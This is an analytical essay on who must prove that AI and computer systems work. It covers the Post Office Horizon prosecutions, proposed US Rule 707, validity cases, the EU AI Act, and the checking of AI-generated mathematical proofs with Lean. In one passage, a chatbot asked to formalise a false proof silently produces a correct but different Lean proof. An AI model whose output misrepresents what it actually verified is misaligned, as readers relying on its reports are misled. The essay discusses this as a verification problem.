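A patient who decides not to use a symptom checker has not claimed that it is dangerous, so she has nothing to prove. The developer has made a claim, even if the small print reads "for information only", because a button marked "Check my symptoms" implies that the program can check them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) counts claims conveyed by interfaces and decision practices as well as those in the documentation. This seems right, since otherwise a developer could shift the burden with a disclaimer. But a critic who says that a program kills patients is also making a claim, and should have evidence for it. The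 first premise is therefore not enough without the others.

The developer knows what data it used, what its tests found and which faults customers have reported, while an outsider would have to start from nothing. Making the developer prove that the system works also gives it a reason to disclose what it knows. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that companies selling forensic software are reluctant to disclose their methods. A company that has to prove its software works will fail if it withholds the evidence, whereas secrecy would help it if critics had to prove the software faulty.

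But a hospital knows more than a developer does about its own patients and staff. Mukundan and colleagues would therefore have the provider supply evidence of what the system can do and its known limitations, and have the institution using it justify its use locally.

Invented figures can illustrate the premise about gains and harms. Suppose a clinic saves £20 per scan by using a program instead of a second radiologist. Each additional wrong result costs the clinic £500 in complaints and repeat work, and does the patient harm worth £50,000, which the clinic never pays for. The clinic comes out ahead if the program adds errors in fewer than 4% of scans (20 ÷ 500). If it also counted the patients' harm, that limit would fall to about 0.04% (20 ÷ 50,500). Even an honest clinic might therefore stop looking for errors once it had shown that the program added them in fewer than 4% of scans, a limit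 about a hundred times higher than the one that counts patients' harm.

The premises do not always place the burden of proof on the same party. A volunteer who gives away a program gains little from it and may not know who uses it, so a hospital that installs it should bear most of the burden. A man who tries an unvalidated fitness app on himself bears the consequences of its errors. He still needs honest information from the developer, but the case for making him wait until someone proves that the app works is much weaker.

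### Does this protect bad existing practice?

If a new system must be proven to work before it replaces an old method, the old method stays in use whenever evidence is lacking, even if nobody ever tested that method. Suppose a benefits office takes nine months to decide claims and gets a quarter of them wrong. It would be unreasonable to reject a faster program because its developer could not show that it was nearly perfect.

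The reply is that the developer only has to show that the program is better than the available alternatives, so the worse the office performs now, the less the developer has to prove. Mukundan and colleagues want assessors to compare a proposed service with existing practice and with less intrusive options. They would also let institutions run controlled evaluations, with safeguards, before permitting disputed decisions against anyone. For example, the office could run the program on old claims next month without refusing anyone.

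This answers most of the objection, but claimants still wait nine months while the office tests the program, and some of them would have done better with it. The earlier calculation about a medical program showed that immediate use can save more lives than a trial if people already have very strong grounds for expecting success, but they rarely have such grounds with an unvalidated system.

### Do people face the same demand?

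An employer who introduces a hiring program may have to justify its scores, which looks like a double standard because the manager who used to interview applicants never had to justify his hunches.

Mukundan and colleagues accept the point but draw the opposite conclusion. An employer that replaces a score with interviews or work samples still needs evidence that those work. If interviews turn out to predict nothing, the employer should stop relying on them, but their failure would not show that the program works. Some human experts do face a formal demand for evidence. In American federal courts, a party that calls an expert has to show that the expert's methods are reliable, although PCAST's findings on fingerprints and bite marks suggest that judges have often been lenient.

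There is also a practical reason to begin with the program. A program sold to a thousand employers can reject the same applicant at all of them, while one manager's prejudice affects only the people he interviews.

### Does it shut out small developers?

A developer who wants to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, according to the rule of three. If a specialist charges £50 to establish the right answer in each case, the fees come to £150,000. A large company could easily afford this, but a firm of four people might give up, and the market could end up with a few rich suppliers and no better products.

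A small firm can reduce the amount of evidence it has to produce by claiming less for its system. A program that only sorts letters into "urgent" and "not urgent" for a clerk to read needs less evidence than one that answers them. Public bodies could also maintain test sets that developers do not see in advance, so that firms do not each have to build their own. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that institutions using the same system share the provider's evidence, as long as each institution still justifies its local use.

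If the firm cannot afford the remaining cost, someone else has to pay it or go without the evidence. Excusing small developers from testing would not make their errors less harmful, and it would shift the cost to people who are usually poorer than the firm and know less about the program. English courts have shown what can happen when they shift the cost this way.

### The English presumption that computers work

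English judges have long presumed that a mechanical instrument was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. This saves time because a prosecutor in a traffic case, for example, does not have to call an engineer to prove that the lights were changing normally.

For a while Parliament treated computers differently. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The requirement was less strict than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerised tills had been working properly.

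In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section missed the most common source of error, people typing in the wrong data, and that certifying ever more complex systems was becoming impractical. It also thought users would notice most computer errors immediately. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000. The old presumption for instruments then applied to computers too.

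A defendant can rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly. The prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant first has to produce some evidence that the computer may have been wrong. This is fairly easy for a defendant who can see the error records, but very hard without them.

The Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, at about the same time. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, many of them for theft or false accounting, and some went to prison. Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in 2010, had argued that the software was at fault and repeatedly asked for records of its errors.

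In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that the first version was not remotely robust. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a real loss and expecting the accused to show otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

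The appeals succeeded mainly because the Post Office had failed to disclose evidence that it had a duty to disclose. The presumption made that failure more damaging, because a defendant without the error records could not raise the doubt that would have forced the Post Office to prove its case. Every premise of the argument about burdens supported placing the burden of proof on the Post Office, which said that money was missing, could get the records from Fujitsu, and recovered the alleged losses from people who lost their homes and savings.

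Horizon also shows why it is a mistake to trust a reported shortfall because computers are usually right. Suppose a network of 14,000 branches balances its accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in 1 account in 10,000. That is about 17 false shortfalls a year, or 250 in fifteen years. If sub-postmasters also take money in 1 account in 10,000, half of all the shortfalls are false, even though the software gets 99.99% of the accounts right. The court sees only the accounts with shortfalls, so the presumption that the computer is right would be wrong in about half of its cases.

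Restoring section 69 might not help, because the shop satisfied it so easily. In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed two stages. The party relying on the computer would first disclose records that a well-run organisation should already have, such as a list of known errors and reports of security audits. It would have to prove more only if the records were missing or gave reason for doubt. This would keep costs low in ordinary cases and would have greatly helped Misra.

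The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It suggested excluding everyday digital material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from any new rule. The call, which did not itself change the law, closed that April, and in the following months ministers said they were still considering the responses.

### How American courts test experts

In American federal courts, the party that offers expert evidence has the burden of showing that it is reliable. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. Until then, many courts had asked only whether an expert's method was generally accepted in the field. The Supreme Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether the method was reliable enough to present to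 a jury. A judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods, and apply them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Many courts had been admitting doubtful experts and leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give them.

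Rule 702 governs witnesses. If an expert uses an AI system to reach her conclusion, the judge can examine the system through her. But a party might instead call a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to him, because he knows nothing about the system's reliability and offers no opinion of his own. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats the rule-makers' example of an AI report in a malpractice case that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. Another doctor who testified to the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702.

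### Proposed Rule 707

The judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules wanted to close the gap by holding machine output to the standards "applicable if a human expert were to testify" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). Their proposed Rule 707 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

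The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. According to Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which contains the committee's report and draft minutes from May, the committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

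The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed proposed Rule of Evidence 707 because AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony, and parties should not be able to use them to avoid the safeguards for experts. Opponents objected for different reasons. The American Association for Justice thought the rule too broad, since it might cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit routinely. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford specialists to analyse complex systems. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's aim but expected its text to let in more unreliable evidence, because parties might take it as an invitation to offer AI output without an expert (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026).

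They also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. One witness, in testimony for a January hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Justice Department called the problem anticipatory and said it would prefer no Rule 707 at all. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that analyzes the copy to infer who knows whom. The copy may need no expert, but an analyst would otherwise have to defend that sort of inference in court. The January witness and Owens could both be right, because evidence that a court admits without argument may never appear in a published decision.

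The committee revised the rule after the comments. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires a party to give its opponent notice. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note tells judges to consider:

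- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how it works.

According to the note, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown a system to be reliable if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. Opacity counts against the evidence but does not rule it out, much as London and Durán would want.

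Even with a good rule on admitting AI evidence, a lawyer can't cross-examine a program in front of the jury as she could a human expert. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert there to answer questions. The committee's note suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a warning seems worth giving, but it does not tell jurors how reliable the evidence is.

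The committee decided in May 2026 not to go ahead with Rule 707 yet, and in early June the standing committee above it sent the rule back for further study. The committee held its autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a law firm's account, says that the invited panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, and that the committee appeared split. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Neither reports a vote, so the rule remains a draft. Even if the committee revives it, the process will be slow. The committee's chair said in May that a rule on deepfakes published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so a year's delay would make it December 2029.

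That other rule, a draft Rule 901(c), splits the burden when a party claims that a recording is a deepfake, meaning a fake made with AI. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the recording is fake. The party offering it would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine. Without the first step, any defendant could delay a trial just by claiming that a recording is a deepfake. But the Justice Department's representative asked how a challenger could produce such evidence if the fake is undetectable, a problem much like the one the sub-postmasters faced. The committee's adviser answered that there may be other signs, such as which device a file came from. The challenger can use those signs only if they can examine the device, so a rule that splits the burden also needs a duty to disclose.

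### The validity case

Courts decide about evidence one case at a time, and usually after the harm. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to justify consequential uses of AI beforehand, in a document they call a validity case. For each claim about people that supports a decision, the institution would have to explain:

- exactly what it claims, about whom, and for what decision
- why the data measure what the claim is about
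- what else could explain the same results
- why the evidence applies to these people in this setting
- how much reliance the evidence justifies
- who answers a challenge, and who can correct the decision
- what would make the institution test again or stop.

An assessor, independent where the stakes are high or the assumptions disputed, then reaches one of four findings:

1. The claim has no defensible meaning. The institution has to reformulate or withdraw it.
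2. The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is too weak. The institution has to get more, use the system for less, or not rely on it.
3. The evidence supports a limited use. The institution may rely on the system for that use only, and must monitor it.
4. The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails. The institution has to suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

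The person affected by a system's judgment does not have to disprove it. If a program labels a job applicant dishonest, she can hardly prove that she is honest, and she has no access to the data behind the label. She can challenge the program's assumptions and ask for reasons, but even if she doesn't, the employer should not rely on a label it can't support.

Some claims are fairly easy to support. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors have defined the condition, it has visible signs, and in 2016 researchers compared a program's results with ophthalmologists' judgements and found high accuracy. This supports the claim that the program can detect the disease in such photographs. A clinic would need further evidence from its own setting before letting the program decide on referrals or treatment.

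### A retention score that managers read as diligence

The main example is a hypothetical employer who wants to reject applicants automatically. The employer uses a program that predicts whether someone will stay in the job for a year, and its predictions have been accurate for past employees. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is making three claims, and each needs different evidence.

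| Claim | What the employer has | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers are less likely to stay a year | A good record, but only among people it hired | Test the score on the people who now apply |
| Low scorers lack diligence | Nothing | Withdraw the claim, including from managers' guidance and the reasons given to applicants |
| Rejecting low scorers improves recruitment | Nothing | No automatic rejection until someone has tested the policy |

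An invented example shows how much the claims differ. Out of 100 low-scoring employees, 60 leave within a year: 45 because they find better pay or cannot manage the shifts, and 15 because they are dismissed for poor work. Out of 100 high scorers, only 20 leave. The score predicts retention well, but 85 of the 100 low scorers gave the employer no reason to complain about their work. Automatically rejecting low scorers would also turn away the 40 who would have stayed.

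More data of the same kind would not settle why low scorers leave. If they leave because they are lazy, or because they live far away, the employer's records of who stayed could look identical. Mukundan and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to show how a missing factor distorts the picture. Suppose an outcome Y depends on two things, X₁ and X₂:

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + random error

An analyst who leaves X₂ out will find that Y rises with X₁ at the rate

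b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) ÷ Var(X₁)

The last fraction is how much X₂ tends to rise when X₁ rises by one unit. Let Y be the months that an employee stays, X₁ the years the employee spent in the previous job, and X₂ whether the employee has a short commute (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose each year in the previous job really adds 1 month, a short commute adds 6 months, and each extra year in the previous job goes with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of a short commute. The analyst, who leaves out X₂, finds 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6 months per year. More than a third of the apparent effect of a steady character is the effect of living nearby. The analyst's predictions can still be good, but they may get worse if the firm provides a staff bus and living nearby starts to matter less.

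An applicant may be able to show that the comparison does not suit her, for example because she left her last job after four months to nurse her father, who has since died. This gives the employer a reason to reconsider whether people with similar records are a good guide to whether she will stay. It doesn't provide a new probability that she will, and Mukundan and colleagues don't claim that it does.

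An employer who only wants people to stay can use the score to predict retention without knowing what it measures, just as a lecturer can use olympiad marks to predict marks in linear algebra. This is justified if the forecast holds for the present applicants and retention is a proper ground for choosing among them. It would not justify telling an applicant that she lacks diligence, because that claim depends on what the score measures.

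Nobody has yet shown that assessors using this proposal would agree with one another or that it would improve decisions, and Mukundan and colleagues say that it needs this kind of evaluation. They set no numerical thresholds. Their legal argument extends a 2017 Indian Supreme Court judgment on the right to privacy, which did not itself impose such a duty. An institution could also fill in the document without thinking, so assessors need the knowledge and independence to reject it.

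### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts much of this burden into law. It lists uses such as recruitment, access to education and credit scoring as high-risk. Before selling a system for such a use, the provider has to manage its risks, test it, document it, and ensure it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for bias and to state its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For the hiring program, an accurate statement would be that the data record how long people stayed, not how hard they worked.

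The institution using the system has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. The Act also bans a few kinds of inference outright. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators banned this use because the evidence was weak and the possible harm was great, and the Act's preamble cites doubts about the scientific basis of such systems.

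The Act sets duties for a system and its intended purpose, while a validity case addresses each claim separately. If a provider sells a program for predicting retention and a manager reads its scores as a measure of diligence, the provider could still have met all its duties under the Act. The Act also lets most providers of high-risk systems, including hiring programs, assess their own compliance, whereas Mukundan and colleagues want independent assessment where the consequences are severe. However, the Act is binding, and breaches of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Small firms can submit simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines.

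Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law. Data protection law gives her the right to correct inaccurate records, but her employment dates may be accurate, and she disputes the conclusion the employer drew from them.

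## New and contested claims made by an AI system

An employer can compare an AI system's retention scores with how long employees actually stayed. But if a system produces a proof of a previously unproved theorem, or points to an enzyme nobody has described, there is no known answer to compare it with. People often respond that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This advice is sound only once someone has specified what makes a claim extraordinary and how much evidence is enough.

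### From Hume to Sagan

The idea goes back at least to David Hume's essay on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume held that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be an even greater miracle for the testimony to be false. He was weighing the improbability of the event against the improbability that the witness was lying or mistaken.

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a numerical example of this in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). An urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten says it was white. In 10,000 such draws, the ball would be white about 10 times, and the witness would say so 9 times. It would be black 9,990 times, and he would wrongly report white 999 times. Only 9 of his 1,008 reports of white would be true, less than 1%.

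Laplace also considered an urn with a thousand numbered balls. If the same witness reports that number 79 was drawn, the report has a 90% chance of being true, even though the event was just as improbable beforehand. A mistaken witness could name any of 999 numbers, so he would seldom name 79. Evidence is strong if it would rarely turn up when the claim is false, which is also why people are right to believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers.

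The astronomer Carl Sagan made the modern wording, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979) and the television series *Cosmos*. Under Bayes' rule, this means that a claim with a low prior probability needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, the odds are 1:999, so a likelihood ratio of 999 makes the claim as likely as not, and a ratio of about 19,000 makes it 95% probable. Any kind of evidence will do if its likelihood ratio is high enough.

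### When the source is an untested system

Suppose people put claims to an AI system, and it asserts 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The screening program in the first section had the same rates, so the system's assertion also has a likelihood ratio of 18. For a claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000,

odds after the assertion = 1:999 × 18 = 18:999

which is a probability of 18 ÷ 1,017, or about 1.8%. Among 100,000 such claims, 100 would be true. The system would assert 90 of them, along with 4,995 false ones.

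Nobody knows the false positive rate of an unvalidated system, but testers can estimate it by giving the system n claims they know to be false. If the system rejects all of them, its false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The table assumes the system still asserts 90% of true claims.

| False claims rejected, with no mistakes | False positive rate below | Likelihood ratio at least | Probability of the 1-in-1,000 claim at least |
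|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 90 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 47% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 18,000 | 95% |

Reaching roughly even odds on one surprising claim therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. The false claims also have to resemble the new one. If the claim is a theorem, they should be statements that a good mathematician could easily believe, because rejecting 3,000 statements as obviously false as "7 is an even number" would be no evidence. Few fields have 3,000 suitable falsehoods that the system has not already read about.

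Checking the claim itself, where possible, is much quicker. Suppose a check passes every true claim and only 1 in 1,000 false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the system's. A pass then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1,000, from 18:999 to 18,000:999, which is a probability of about 95%. For a claim from the mediocre system above, passing one such check gives as much confidence as 60,000 clean trials would.

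### Does the maxim protect orthodoxy?

In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016), the geophysicist David Deming objects that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so people use the maxim to dismiss claims that are merely new or unpopular. He reads Hume as applying it only to claims that a massive body of evidence directly contradicts. He defines extraordinary evidence as just a very large number of ordinary observations.

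Experts have sometimes dismissed new claims that later proved correct. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suggested that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Many doctors dismissed the idea because they thought bacteria could not survive in stomach acid, but trials of antibiotics later showed that Marshall and Warren were right.

Putting numbers on the maxim makes this kind of dogmatism easier to spot. Suppose one doctor gives the claim about the bacteria a prior probability of 1 in 10 and another gives it 1 in 10,000. A trial with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the first doctor's probability to about 99%, but the second's to only about 9%. A second, independent trial of the same strength raises the second doctor's to about 99% as well. Only a doctor whose prior was zero would never be persuaded. A sceptic who invokes the maxim should therefore say in advance what result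 would change her mind.

Deming's definition seems too narrow, because a claim can deserve a low prior when most claims of its type fail, even if no observation contradicts it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved this conjecture about prime numbers every year, and that almost all of them are wrong. Most mathematicians already believed the conjecture, but the claim that any particular document proved it had a low prior. That low prior justifies checking such a document carefully, but not refusing to read it.

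### Failures that nobody publishes

The proportion of a developer's published results that are wrong depends heavily on the attempts it leaves out. Suppose a developer gives a system 5,000 conjectures, of which 250 are true. The system proves 90% of the true ones, or 225, and writes a faulty proof of each of the 4,750 false ones. A weak check, perhaps a second AI model reading the text, passes 2% of the faulty proofs, or 95. The developer publishes 320 results, of which 95 (about 30%) are wrong.

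If half of the 5,000 conjectures had been true, the developer would have published 2,250 good results and 50 bad ones, so about 2% of the papers would be wrong. A reader who knew only that the check lets through 2% of faulty proofs might expect that error rate whatever share of the conjectures was true. Readers cannot tell that share from the papers themselves, so they need to know how many problems the system tried and how hard they were.

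A strict check keeps published errors rare, even if the developer doesn't report the system's failures. If the system attempted 5,000 problems and the check passed only 1 faulty proof in 10,000, the developer would expect to publish fewer than one wrong result. The failures would still matter to anyone judging the system. If it solved only 225 of the 5,000 problems, its success rate would be below 5%, which readers couldn't work out from a list of its successes.

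OpenAI has disclosed its failures to varying degrees. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten problems in a set written by outside experts, so readers knew how many it had attempted. When the company published ten mathematical results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt but failed to solve. It did give a total for its much larger October release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so perhaps about 9% of the problems led to a published result. OpenAI may have left out correct answers that it found uninteresting, so this share is not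 quite a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well.

### Erdős's problems, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

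Checking the mathematics would not have exposed this error, because the mistake was in the word "unsolved". An announcement of a discovery usually contains several claims: that the result is true, that it is new, and that the system found it without help. Each claim needs its own evidence. A message to Bloom would probably have been enough to check whether the result was new.

The next announcement about an Erdős problem went much better. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points make four such pairs if they form a square with sides of length one, and five if they form two equilateral triangles of that side length that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to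 zero as n grows. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

Most experts had believed the conjecture, so its disproof was surprising. But a publicly named group of outside mathematicians who know the field checked the whole proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Bloom, one of the contributors, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes".

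### Navier–Stokes and the proof checker

By the summer, AI systems were producing proofs faster than people could read them, and mathematicians relied more on Lean, a programming language in which one can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check each step. Translating a proof into such a language is called formalisation. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking, using basic logical axioms. If the code compiles with no gaps, the kernel has accepted every step. Like the seating plan in the dinner-party example, the formal proof is a witness that someone can check without trusting whoever produced it.

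On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's system concluded that it can. According to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*, about 10,000 copies of the model, working together, took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise it.

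Mathematicians accepted the result even though they found the 166-page written proof very hard to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University attributes the consensus to the Lean code, which compiled as expected (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The Clay Institute was more careful and called the problem "apparently" solved.

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the formal proof and the written proof differ. A toy example of theirs shows how this can happen. Take the claim that

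p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, as one can see by setting x = 0, where p(x) is 1 but the product is −1. They asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean. It returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code compiled, although the argument that it supposedly translated was false.

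Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof. For example, the paper claims to control the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker. They claim only that the Lean code does not confirm the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI's explanation is that its models may have found two different proofs.

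A mathematician can rely on the theorem that the kernel checked, but if she borrows the m + 4 estimate from the paper for her own proof, she is relying on something the kernel never checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still compare a particular paper with its code.

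### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae, and the company warned that some of the others might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised another 14, correcting proofs, hypotheses and, in one case, a citation.

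Press reports do not make clear whether OpenAI had formalised any of the three withdrawn papers. It probably had not, because the Lean kernel would have rejected the faulty step. A complete formalisation would have needed a different argument or a different theorem, which the Navier–Stokes case shows is possible. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Reports differ on who found the error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it.

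Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts would be an error rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the errors someone has noticed. If careful readers had covered a tenth of the manuscripts by then, about thirty would be expected to be faulty in all. Even that estimate is uncertain, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the part nobody had formalised.

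OpenAI has attached a note to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap, and promises further corrections and formalisations. Outside review will be slower, and mathematicians who spoke to *Scientific American* thought understanding all the material could take months or years. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and found that only one had a formal proof.

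The release also shows how easily readers can mistake consultation for endorsement. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by the group. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its participation did not validate them.

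Later in October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, has a sound mathematical foundation. This is part of another million-dollar problem. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders had only the system's assertion and its record to go on. That record includes both remarkable successes and the withdrawals, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the model produces long proofs that fail. Until the company releases the proof, other researchers have little reason to treat the question as settled.

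### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published no paper with the argument, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody could read that much, so others checked it by machine. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes what he did over the following day:

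1. He displayed the five theorems exactly as the code states them and explained why they express the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalised form.
2. He searched the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
3. He compiled all 175,187 files and ran every one through Lean's kernel again.
4. He ran the proof through a second kernel, which other people had written independently.

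On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it, Sutherland and others ran their own checks, and every check succeeded.

The first two steps matter most, because a kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its user meant to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The statement becomes trivial, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number, as in 10 = 1 + 9. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved.

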